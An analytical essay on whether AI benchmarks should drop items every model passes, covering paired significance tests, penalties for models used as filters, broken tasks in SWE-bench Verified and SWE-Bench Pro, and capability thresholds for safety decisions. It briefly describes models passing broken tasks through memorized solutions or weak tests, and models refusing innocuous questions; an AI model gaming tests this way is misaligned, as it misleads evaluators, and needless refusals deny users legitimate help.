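|---|---|---|
| Model A | 82 (82%) | 42 (70%) |
| Model B | 76 (76%) | 36 (60%) |
| Gap | 6 points | 10 points |
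| Standard error of the gap | 5.7 points | 8.7 points |

A is six items ahead in both columns. Removing the 40 items subtracts 40 from each model's total, so it can't change their order. The gap grows only because each item now counts for 1/60 of the score instead of 1/100.

Luck also matters more when there are fewer items. The usual test for two separate scores divides the gap by its standard error:

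z = (p_A − p_B) / √[(p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)) / n]

Here z rises only from 1.04 to 1.15, still far below the 1.96 needed for significance. Even that small rise comes from the test's assumption that a model's results are equally uncertain on every item, which makes the formula include chance variation on 40 items that every model reliably passes.

A paired test avoids this by comparing the models item by item. In McNemar's test, b is the number of items that only A solves and c is the number that only B solves. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the test calculates how often coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as b and c. The calculation doesn't include items that both models pass, so deleting 40 of them has no effect on the result.

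The pattern of disagreements matters far more. The scores of 82 and 76 are compatible with any of these rows:

| Only A solves | Only B solves | Chance of a split this uneven if the models are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 3% |
| 14 | 8 | 29% |
| 24 | 18 | 44% |

Only the first row would be significant at the usual 5% level. Evaluators who have results for each item can therefore learn more from comparing models item by item than from deleting easy items. On OpenGameEval, for example, this paired comparison distinguished 34 pairs of models that their separate scores could not.

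Removing items that both systems pass doesn't break ties either. In the CORE-Bench v1.1 results from Nadgir and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 32 of 39 tasks with each of two scaffolds, including 26 that it passed with both. Without those 26, it would have passed 6 of the remaining 13 with each.

### How the order can change

A hypothetical model C solves 78 of the 100 items but only 34 of the 40 that the evaluators delete. After the deletion, it scores 44 of 60, or 73.3%. It moves from 4 points behind A to 3.3 points ahead because its six mistakes on easy items no longer count.

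Model A answers 6 more of the deleted items correctly than model C but 2 fewer of the kept ones, so it leads by 4 items on the whole benchmark. Deleting items reverses the order of two models whenever the leader's advantage on those items is larger than its lead on the whole benchmark.

Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, gives the same relation in terms of scores. If evaluators delete a share W of the items, then

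lead on all items = (1 − W) × lead on kept items + W × lead on deleted items

Readers who see only the filtered scores can calculate how far the leading model would have to trail on the deleted items to lose its lead on the full pool. *MMGist* deleted 68.8% of its pool. If every item counts equally, a model that leads by 2 points on the kept items would be behind on the full pool if it trailed by more than about 0.9 points on the deleted ones.

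Li describes a case in which researchers rescored the top 30 systems on SWE-bench Verified using only the items that some, but not all, of the top 20 had solved. Three pairs of adjacently ranked systems swapped places. Each swap must have involved a system from outside the top 20, because the top 20 all had the same result on every removed item. Paired tests showed no significant difference between any two neighbours before or after the change, so the swaps are weak evidence about which system is better.

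The models' ranking can also change when every model passes every deleted item, if the overall score is an average of category scores. Suppose models D and E take a benchmark with two categories of 50 items each, and evaluators delete 20 second-category items that both models pass.

| | Category 1 | Category 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, before | 46/50 (92%) | 30/50 (60%) | 76% |
| E, before | 40/50 (80%) | 35/50 (70%) | 75% |
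| D, after | 46/50 (92%) | 10/30 (33.3%) | 62.7% |
| E, after | 40/50 (80%) | 15/30 (50%) | 65% |

Removing the items widens E's lead in the second category from 10 points to 16.7 but leaves D's lead in the first at 12, so E moves ahead overall.

*MMGist* compares models before and after filtering by their average over 18 benchmarks, and its filters kept 96.0% of one benchmark and 15.7% of another. GPT-5 fell from fifth place to eighth after filtering, but it had led the next three models by only 0.4 points. On the filtered items, it is eighth by the average over categories but sixth if every item counts equally, so its exact place depends on the averaging method as well as on the deletions.

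### Faulty items become a larger share

Suppose 5 of a benchmark's 100 items have faults that make the grader reject correct answers. Models will usually fail these items, so a filter that removes easy items will keep them. If evaluators delete 60 easy items, the faulty share rises from 5% to 12.5%, and the best score a model can earn by answering correctly falls from 95% to 87.5%. If they delete 80, a quarter of the remaining items are faulty. The filter will tend to remove items whose faults make them too easy, which lowers the share of those items.

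The larger share of faulty items distorts comparisons between models only if some models pass the five items and others fail them. A model might pass one by having memorized the exact solution that the grader expects. Such items already made comparisons misleading before the deletion, but each is now worth 2.5 points instead of 1.

OpenAI found this kind of concentration in SWE-bench Verified and announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it would stop relying on the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which raised the question of whether the remaining failures came from limits of the models or flaws in the benchmark. OpenAI audited the 27.6% of items that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 items, had tests that rejected working solutions. If all the other items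 were sound, faulty items would make up about 16% of the benchmark but 59% of the items that models often fail.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. As OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains, an automated filter first read the instructions, tests and models' attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286. Two separate reviews then examined the flagged tasks:

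- AI agents investigated each task with access to its code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review classed 200 tasks (27.4%) as broken.
- Five software engineers examined each task. This review classed 249 (34.1%) as broken.

OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that had passed the filter, so the true share could be higher.

If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solves every sound task and no broken one scores about 70%. OpenAI doesn't state this as a ceiling, and models can exceed it by passing broken tasks. The best score had already reached 80.3%, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. A model with that score passes 587 tasks. Only 531 tasks are outside the 200 that the first review classed as broken, so at least 56 of the model's passes were on broken tasks, or at least 105 by the engineers' count.

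Models can pass some broken tasks with incomplete repairs because the tests are too weak. The engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. A model may also pass an over-strict test by guessing or remembering the details it requires. Among models that score above 70%, a higher score may therefore partly reflect success on broken tasks.

Deleting easy tasks would make the problem of broken tasks worse by raising their share of the benchmark. If evaluators removed 350 sound tasks that every leading model passes, the 200 broken ones would be more than half of the 381 left. *MMGist* avoided this problem by running a separate filter for defective items. Anyone who deletes easy items should also filter for defects, starting with the items that most models fail.

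### CORE-Bench after the repairs

Fixing faulty items doesn't necessarily separate the leading models. After Nadgir and colleagues repaired CORE-Bench, the top agent scored 100% and the next five each scored 97.4%.

The top agent differs from each of the other five on a single task. If evaluators deleted the 38 tasks that both agents in a pair passed, the two would score 100% and 0% on the one remaining task. A paired test would find no significant difference before or after the deletion. To reach the usual significance threshold, the test requires at least six disagreements, all in the same direction. At a rate of one disagreement in 39 tasks, that would take about 234 tasks.

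Repair separated agents more on SWE-bench Verified than on CORE-Bench. On SWE-bench Verified, the stricter tests rejected faulty patches, which lowered some agents' scores more than others. Many of the CORE-Bench repairs fixed graders that had rejected correct answers, which tends to raise scores. The leading agents also kept passing after the shortcuts were removed, so their near-tie seems to reflect real ability at these tasks.

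### The models used for filtering lose ground

Model C overtook model A because C had failed some deleted items that A had passed. This is more likely if evaluators use A's results but not C's to decide what to delete, because the filter then tends to remove items that A passes and keep items that A fails.

In an early demonstration, *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four English-language test sets against each of 18 models in turn. Their method trains simple classifiers on a model's internal representation of the items, deletes the items that enough of these classifiers get right, and repeats this on the remaining items. They then compared the scores of 18 separately trained models on each filtered set.

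When the filter and the tested model came from the same base model, the tested model typically fell several places in the ranking. The weakest models were already at the bottom and could not fall further, and no model rose. Even without these cases, the ranking changed with the choice of filter.

Some of the reordering was probably luck. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. After items were filtered using the strongest model, no model scored above 45%, and guessing among the three answers gives 33%. When scores are this close together, a few lucky guesses can change a model's rank. But if luck were the only cause, some models would have risen in rank when they were used to filter the items, and none did.

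Phang and colleagues also found that stronger filters left a larger share of items whose labels people had disagreed about. They could not tell whether those items were hard, ambiguous or mislabelled. If some are faulty, filtering concentrates faults here too.

The handicap can be severe when people write items specifically to defeat one model. In two rounds of the ANLI test set, writers tried to fool the model RoBERTa-Large. It then scored well below chance on those items, while most other models scored near chance.

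More recent benchmarks usually filter with a panel of models, but Li shows why each member is still at a disadvantage. Suppose model A is on a panel of four, and evaluators keep only the items that fewer than two members pass. A's vote matters only when exactly one of the other three passes an item. The evaluators then delete the item if A passes it and keep it if A fails it, so A's vote can't raise its own score on the kept items. Li proves that this holds for any panel and any threshold, as long as the evaluators use the same answers for filtering and scoring.

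The size of the penalty depends mostly on the size of the panel. Li measured the penalty by drawing panels at random and replacing members with outside models, using stored results from MMLU and from BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks.

| Benchmark | Penalty with 8 models on the panel | Penalty with a large panel |
|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 4.07 points | 0.39 points (96 models) |
| MMLU | 6.48 points | 1.03 points (64 models) |

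A penalty of 4 to 6 points is larger than the gaps between many leading models. Collecting new answers for scoring reduces the penalty but doesn't eliminate it. When Li filtered items using answers to one version of the BigCodeBench prompts and scored models using answers to another, members of an eight-model panel still lost 1.24 points.

Removing items can also lower the relative scores of models from the same family as panel members. Li compared panels in which four of the eight models came from one family with panels in which only one did. Other models from that family scored 0.66 points lower on the items kept by the first kind of panel than on those kept by the second, relative to similar models from other families.

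Four of the eight models used to filter questions for MMLU-Pro came from the Llama 2 family. Li compared the five filter models that have stored MMLU results with models of similar overall accuracy that weren't used for filtering. On the MMLU questions that MMLU-Pro kept, the five scored 1.68 points lower. Llama-2-13b scored 5.36 points lower, but Yi-6B scored about one point higher. MMLU-Pro also removed questions in a later review, so the filter models may not account for the whole difference.

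A penalty can be fair. If a filter deletes questions that a model answered without seeing the image, the model loses credit it may not have earned. But other models keep credit for questions the panel missed, where they may have used the same shortcut. Publishing every model's score without images would treat them all alike.

### Items that are trivial only for the best models

Filtering with the strongest models avoids deleting items they still fail, but it can delete items that separate weaker models. The data in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* show how often this could happen. The researchers sampled items that the three strongest reference models had all solved and counted how many every model in the comparison had also solved.

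| Field | Solved by the three strongest reference models | Also solved by every other model |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 200 | 140 |
| Mathematics | 200 | 102 |
| Coding | 159 | 52 |
| Cybersecurity | 149 | 94 |

In coding, at least one model failed each of 107 of the 159 items that the strictest supporters of a top-three rule would delete as solved. The researchers used each model's first attempt, so some of these failures are bad luck, but bad luck probably doesn't explain failures on two thirds of the items.

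The rule for counting an item as saturated also affects how far behind a weak model appears. The researchers measured ability only on items outside the saturated set. When they required eight reference models to solve an item instead of three, more items stayed in the measurement. The estimated science ability of gpt-oss-20b, a small model, fell from 0.01 to −0.95, while the estimates for the strongest new models changed by less than 0.05.

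An estimate from all the science items put gpt-oss-20b at 0.10, so the lower figure isn't necessarily the better one. But a small model's distance from the leaders can evidently depend on the cutoff evaluators choose for removing items. Phang and colleagues saw a related effect on three of their four test sets, where the weakest models scored slightly higher as the filter model got stronger.

An evaluator who wants to compare small models should therefore filter with small models other than the ones being compared, because filtering penalizes the models used for it. The best choice is a group with a similar range of ability, preferably from other model families.

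### Testing removal on models that took no part

An experiment could settle the dispute over rankings. Evaluators would use one group of models to choose which items to delete, then rank a second, unrelated group on both the full and filtered benchmarks. They would count the pairs of models that change order and compare that count with the one produced by a random subset of items the same size as the filtered benchmark. Without this comparison, they might attribute to the filter changes that result from having fewer items.

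Li's results come close to such a test. The last column gives the range that contains 95% of the counts from random subsets.

| Kept items | Pairs of models | Pairs that change order | Range for random subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | 276 | 4 | 1–9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 276 | 2 | 0–6 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 11,628 | 935 | 615–975 |
| MMLU questions kept by MMLU-Pro, 75 models | 2,775 | 261 | 16–39 |
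| The same questions, only the 35 models scoring at least 30% on them | 595 | 7 | 1–8 |

In the first three rows, the selected tasks changed the order of models no more than a random subset of the same size would. BigCodeBench-Hard reorders 8% of pairs, but it keeps only 148 of 1,140 tasks, and a random 148 would reorder about as many. These rows are only partly relevant to trivial items, because the builders chose tasks for SWE-bench Lite by scope and for SWE-bench Verified by human review.

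The fourth row is a clear exception. Most of its excess comes from models that score close to the 25% guessing level on the kept questions. The excess disappears in the fifth row, though Li chose the 30% cut-off after seeing the results. Li found no statistically secure individual reversal in the table.

Li found secure reversals only after adding 79 models descended from the models used to filter MMLU-Pro. In all 36 of these reversals, the model that lost its lead was descended from Llama-2-7b or Llama-2-13b, which were both used in the filter.

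In the published scores for *MMGist*, 15 of the 351 pairs of models change order between the original pool and the filtered set. Seven of the 27 models (four InternVL models, two Kimi models and Step3) come from developers with no model on the filtering panels, and only one of the 21 pairs among these seven changes order.

Ten of the 15 changes involve the five models that *MMGist* used for the image-free filter. In six, one of them loses its lead to a model outside the group, in three, one of them gains the lead from such a model, and in one, two of them swap places. This is consistent with a penalty for models used in the filter, but there are too few cases to establish that.

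These comparisons can show that a ranking changed, but not that it improved. To show improvement, evaluators need results from outside both versions of the benchmark, such as scores on new items that test the same ability. Hofmann and colleagues checked adaptive testing this way. If the filtered benchmark's ranking of outside models predicted the new results better than the full benchmark's ranking did, that would be good evidence for removal. If both predicted them equally well, the remaining arguments for removal would be lower cost and a clearer headline score.

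## Whether a score should rank models or state what they can do

Results on new items can show which version of a benchmark ranks models more accurately, but some readers want a score to tell them what a model can do, not how it ranks. A company deciding whether an agent can handle refunds unsupervised needs to know how often it gets them right, regardless of how other agents do. Educational testers faced the same distinction in the 1960s, when some school tests became too easy for ranking pupils.

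### Two ways to read a test score

During the Second World War, the psychologist Robert Glaser tested trainee bomber crews by comparing each trainee's score with those of earlier trainees. This worked well because the scores were spread out and the military wanted the best candidates for a limited number of places. ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014), a retrospective by the testing specialist James Popham, describes how Glaser then moved on to programmed instruction, whose developers kept revising their teaching materials until nearly every student learned the content. Because the teaching had worked, scores bunched near the top and comparing students became pointless.

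In 1963 Glaser distinguished two ways to read a test score. A norm-referenced reading compares the test taker with other test takers, and a criterion-referenced reading compares the test taker with a defined skill or body of knowledge. Suppose a student correctly spells 90% of the words on a test that samples a list of 250 hard words. The criterion-referenced reading is that the student can spell about 90% of the list. The norm-referenced reading could be the 98th percentile or the 30th, depending on how other students did.

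Popham and Husek took up the idea in a 1969 paper that became one of the most cited on the subject. They defined criterion-referenced measures as those "used to ascertain an individual's status with respect to some criterion" (quoted in Glass, *Standards and Criteria*, 1976).

Ranking students and measuring what they can do require different items. Test builders who want to rank students choose items that separate them well. Cranton points out in *An Introduction to Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (1976) that this eliminates whatever the students have in common. Builders who want to know what students can do define a set of possible items, such as every sum of two numbers below ten, and draw from it at random. If the draw includes 2 + 3 and every student gets it right, the item stays, because deleting it would understate how many of the sums they can do.

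Popham insists that ranking and describing ability are ways of interpreting scores, not types of test, since the same scores can often support both. Benchmark builders therefore have a reason to be careful about deleting easy items. Evaluators can ignore those items when ranking models, but if the items have been removed, they can't recover which abilities all the models share.

In *The Issue of Item and Test Variance for Criterion-Referenced Tests*, Woodson argues that these tests still need variation. An item may show none in a particular sample, but Woodson holds that it must show some in the population for which the test was designed. This limits the case for keeping items in a benchmark. An item that every current model passes meets Woodson's condition if many older models failed it, but an item that a program can pass by doing nothing probably doesn't. Passing the second kind of item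 is also poor evidence of ability, whether the score is meant to rank models or to state what they can do.

### Which reading a benchmark supports

People who remove saturated items are building a norm-referenced test, which ranks models against each other, and these items contribute little to a ranking. But the items should be kept if the score is supposed to describe what a model can do. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 items drawn at random from a defined set of tasks, so a reasonable estimate is that it can do 90% of the set. If evaluators then delete the items that every model passes, the new score no longer estimates how much of any defined set the model can do.

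However, keeping the easy items does not by itself make a score criterion-referenced. Many benchmarks contain whatever items their builders could find or write, so the share of easy ones is arbitrary. Adding a thousand single-digit sums to a mathematics benchmark could raise every model's score without making it a better measure of mathematical ability.

Glass's examples show that scores can depend heavily on the choice of items, even when the skill is narrow. A reading test had two items for recognizing the letters "ir" in a word. Among second graders, 56% picked out "firm" from "firm", "form" and "farm", while 88% picked out "girl" from "goal", "girl" and "grill". In a New Jersey assessment, seventh graders averaged 86% on addition set out vertically and 46% on addition set out horizontally. Glass concluded that setting a standard such as "eight out of ten correct" in advance is arbitrary,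 and that specifying in more detail how the items are made does little to solve the problem.

A clear definition of the skill still makes a score easier to interpret, even if it can't justify a pass mark. Popham wants definitions that are neither too narrow nor too broad. In the 1960s and 1970s, educators split the curriculum into hundreds of tiny objectives, which overwhelmed teachers. Later, test developers reported results for categories as broad as reading complex texts, so teachers learned little about what to teach next. For a benchmark, "mathematics" is probably too broad and "sums of two numbers below ten" too narrow. A buyer would learn more from a score on something like "reconciling a month of invoices with a bank statement".

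### Easy questions and consistent answers

A user who relies on a model for simple work wants to know how dependably it does things that ought to be easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark to measure this. Its 544 questions come in 136 families of four, and the questions in a family require the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

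The researchers ran 18 models six times on each question. From these results they estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four attempts each, which makes 16 correct answers in a row. If a model answers a question correctly c times out of six, the chance that four attempts drawn from the six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

and the score for the family is the product of these chances over its four questions. This is a severe rule. A model that makes one mistake in 24 attempts gets a third of the credit for the family, because C(5, 4) / C(6, 4) is 5/15.

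| Model | Correct on one attempt | Correct on all 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models average 85.8% in the last column. The stricter rule also spreads the models out. Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on one attempt and by 29.4 points when all 16 attempts must be correct. That gap grows more than fourfold while the margins of error grow about threefold, so the difference between these two models becomes clearer. Nearly saturated questions can therefore help rank models if evaluators repeat them and require consistently correct answers.

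On average, about half of the shortfall comes from questions that a model gets wrong on all six attempts, and half from questions it gets wrong on only some attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra's shortfall comes almost entirely from the first kind. Allowing it four attempts and counting the best one raises its score only from 97.8% to 97.9%, so it must nearly always get about 11 questions wrong and answer nearly all the rest consistently. A user who can't predict which version of a question will fail could fairly call this unreliability, but more attempts wouldn't help.

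Testing only one question per family would also miss failures. When one of the 12 best models failed any question in a family, it usually failed only one and answered the other three correctly every time. In one family about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, although people had checked that it required the same reasoning as the others. An evaluator who had deleted that question as a near-duplicate of three easy ones would have concluded that the models had no trouble with the task.

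### What a suite without easy items would miss

Suppose evaluators used a common filter that deleted every one of these questions that the five leading models answered correctly more than 90% of the time. The models are wrong on about 3.1% of attempts overall, so at most 31% of the questions can have an error rate of 10% or more. The filter would therefore delete at least two thirds of the benchmark. It would delete every question that a model gets wrong once in 20 or 30 attempts, and those are the failures that someone running an automated process thousands of times would most like to know about. The remaining questions would still show that models make elementary mistakes, but would greatly exaggerate how often.

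The questions in *Humanity's First Exam* were also filtered, however. An original question was included only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and each variant had to pass the same test with a panel of seven. Kelly and colleagues did this partly to exclude saturated tasks. The benchmark is thus evidence for keeping questions that are easy for people and that models nearly always pass, but not for keeping questions that no model ever misses. The 85.8% also doesn't estimate how often models fail at everyday tasks, because the researchers looked for blind spots, as they acknowledge. Most of the 18 models came out after the questions were written, so the filter didn't use their answers directly.

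The comparison with people is weaker than the title suggests. The researchers kept a family only if at least three of four people had solved its original question without tools. On the questions they kept, a single person was right 90.8% of the time, below the leading models' scores on one attempt. Nobody tested whether people are consistent across variants. If their mistakes were independent, a person would get all four questions in a family right only about 68% of the time.

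How easy a question is for people is also a poor guide to how easy it is for models. Across 19 types of question, human and model accuracy were negatively correlated (−0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models struggled with counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy. Builders who want to measure minimum ability need to decide whether the questions should be easy for people or for models.

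### Ruling out a dangerous ability

Some AI developers promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold, such as being able to carry out a serious cyberattack with little human help. Failing an easy item suggests that a model is below the threshold. An attack on a company's network requires an agent to find out which machines it can reach, so an agent that can't do this on a practice network is unlikely to manage the whole attack. Passing the item shows very little, because many harmless programs can list the machines on a network.

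The evidence is lopsided, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose evaluators think a model has a 20% chance of being able to carry out the attack. A model that can would pass the easy item 99% of the time, and one that can't would pass it 90% of the time.

| Result on the easy item | Chance that the model could carry out the attack |
|---|---|
| Not yet tested | 20% |
| Pass | 21.6% |
| Fail | 2.4% |

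A failure is evidence that a model lacks an ability only if the model had suitable tools and tried. A model that refuses a request fails the item without showing that it lacks the ability, and models sometimes refuse even innocuous questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of attempts. If an item's answer has leaked, an incapable model can pass, and evaluators miss a chance to rule the ability out. It is much worse for a grader to reject correct work, because a capable model then looks incapable.

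Once a model passes all the easy items, evaluators can no longer use them to rule anything out. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) relays a report by the news site Axios that this has happened to public benchmarks of hacking skill. David Slater, co-founder of the security-testing firm Armadin, told Axios that the firm's agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. By late 2025 his team considered the benchmarks "totally saturated" and "useless". The timing was difficult for US government agencies, which had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for benchmarking frontier models.

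"Useless" is a reasonable verdict for anyone testing the strongest agents, and Slater's firm builds such agents, but it goes too far for other models. An old cyber benchmark may still be enough to clear a small model meant to run on a phone, or to check whether a developer has removed hacking knowledge from a larger one. Evaluators could run the old items first and save the expensive tests for models that pass.

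Deleting items also changes what a model must do to reach a percentage threshold. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores 80% on a 100-item test, and a new model solves 85 items, including 40 that earlier models all passed. If the evaluators have deleted those 40, the new model scores 45 out of 60, or 75%, and no longer triggers the safeguards. The evaluators could lower the threshold to 40 out of 60, or 66.7%, but the two thresholds are equivalent only for models that would pass all 40 deleted items. A model that solves 42 of the kept items and 36 of the deleted ones scores 78% on the full test, below the old threshold, but 70% on the shortened test, above the new one.

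Short tests make thresholds unreliable in another way. In Cranton's example, a student needs at least 70% on a six-item test, which means five correct answers. A student who can do 90% of the possible items will fail about 11% of the time, and one who can do only half will pass about 11% of the time. A teacher might accept both errors, but in a safety decision the first is the dangerous one because a capable model would appear to be below the threshold.

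### Easy items as anchors

Some measures need easy items to fix the scale. METR, a research organization that tests AI agents, reports a time horizon for each model: the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which the model succeeds half the time. In simplified form, the method fits the curve

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent passes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. The curve that fits both has a horizon of four hours. If evaluators delete the one-hour tasks as too easy and have only the 20% result left, a horizon of one hour fits as well as a horizon of eight, with a shallower or steeper curve.

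Deleting individual tasks because models pass them does more harm, since it biases the result. If there were 20 one-hour tasks and the agent passed 16, deleting 12 that every model passes would leave it with 4 out of 8. The curve would put its horizon at one hour instead of four, even though the agent had not changed. Evaluators who want to shorten such a suite should choose tasks by length, or at random within each length, without looking at which models passed them.

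The Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI does something similar with whole benchmarks, using models' scores to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability. Models released years apart often have scores on few of the same benchmarks, so the scale relies on other models and benchmarks to link them. Schools track children from year to year in the same way, using overlapping tests of increasing difficulty.

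A benchmark that every model passes can't be used to place those models on a common ability scale. Suppose a 2023 model scores 50% on an old benchmark and a 2024 model scores 88%. Under the simplest form of item response theory, the 2024 model is about two units more able. A 2026 model should score about 98% on the same benchmark if it is another two units ahead, and 99.8% if it is four units ahead, so a few faulty items would hide the difference. Evaluators have to link the 2026 model to the 2024 one through a harder benchmark on which neither scores near the ceiling. They still need the old benchmark's results to compare the earlier models, but gain little by running it on the newest.

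### What Hardt thinks benchmarks can establish

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on how far benchmarks can be trusted, believes that they are fundamentally broken but can be fixed. In an October 2026 interview in Quanta Magazine, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". His research examines where they went wrong and why they have driven progress anyway.

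Benchmarks may still rank models reliably when their scores are misleading. Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) describes criticisms of benchmarks, including that researchers tune their models to the test over time. Such tuning skews scores as a measure of what models can do, especially in comparisons between machines and people. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, which should have left plenty of room for tuning to the test. Yet the book reports that when researchers checked the ranking of popular models on CIFAR-10, it largely held up.

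The two benchmarks that Quanta Magazine credits with changing the field also compared systems. In 1987, a US defence agency's test of speech recognition showed that the most advanced AI systems did no better than simple statistical methods, and funding for AI dried up. In 2012, a neural network beat other programs at classifying the images in ImageNet, and research shifted towards such networks. Researchers could draw both conclusions without knowing what share of all speech or images the best system could handle.

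This supports removing trivial items as long as the result is published as a ranking, but it also suggests caution about the percentages that come with it. People who want to use a benchmark to decide what a model can be trusted with need to know what the model can do, which is harder to establish than a ranking, and they will keep asking for it. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, one speaker grants that benchmarks may explain less of what people want to know than they used to, but expects people to keep using them because the demand for information is so strong. Another, more optimistic, argues that capable models give benchmarks more to measure.

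### Writing down the claim

Evaluators can usually decide whether to keep a saturated item by writing down, before they see the results, the claim that the score is meant to support. The item is worth keeping if some result on it could change a reader's mind about that claim.

| Claim | What to do with saturated items | What else the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model A repairs software better than model B | Leave them out, or run them rarely | Results for each item, and a filter that used neither model |
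| This agent handles 95% of our refund requests correctly | Keep them in the proportion in which such requests arrive | A random sample of real requests, with repeated attempts |
| This model can't break into a company network unaided | Keep the items that test necessary steps | Good tools, a separate count of refusals, and graders that accept all correct work |
| Agents have improved at a steady rate since 2023 | Keep the results of models that failed some of them | Models and items that link the old results to the new |

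The refund example avoids the problem of arbitrary proportions because the company's requests define the set of tasks. If nine requests in ten are easy, nine items in ten should be easy too. A benchmark builder who can't say what the items are a sample of has no basis for claiming what a model can do, and should use the scores only to rank models.

Writing down the claim also settles questions that look technical. Kelly and colleagues count a refusal as a failure, which gives Claude Opus 5.5 a consistency score of 63.0%. If they counted refusals and other missing answers as correct, the score would be 67.4%. The lower figure better suits a claim about what users will get from the model. Neither is right for a claim about what the model can do, because nobody knows how it would have answered where answers are missing. A written claim would also settle whether counting a table's rows is a shortcut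 in CORE-Bench.

An evaluator who wants both to rank models and to state what they can do needs two scores, but can often compute both from one set of results. Developers already keep regression suites to check that a new model can still do what earlier ones could, rather than to rank models. Public leaderboards could make the same distinction by stating beside each score whether it is meant to rank models or to show what they can do.
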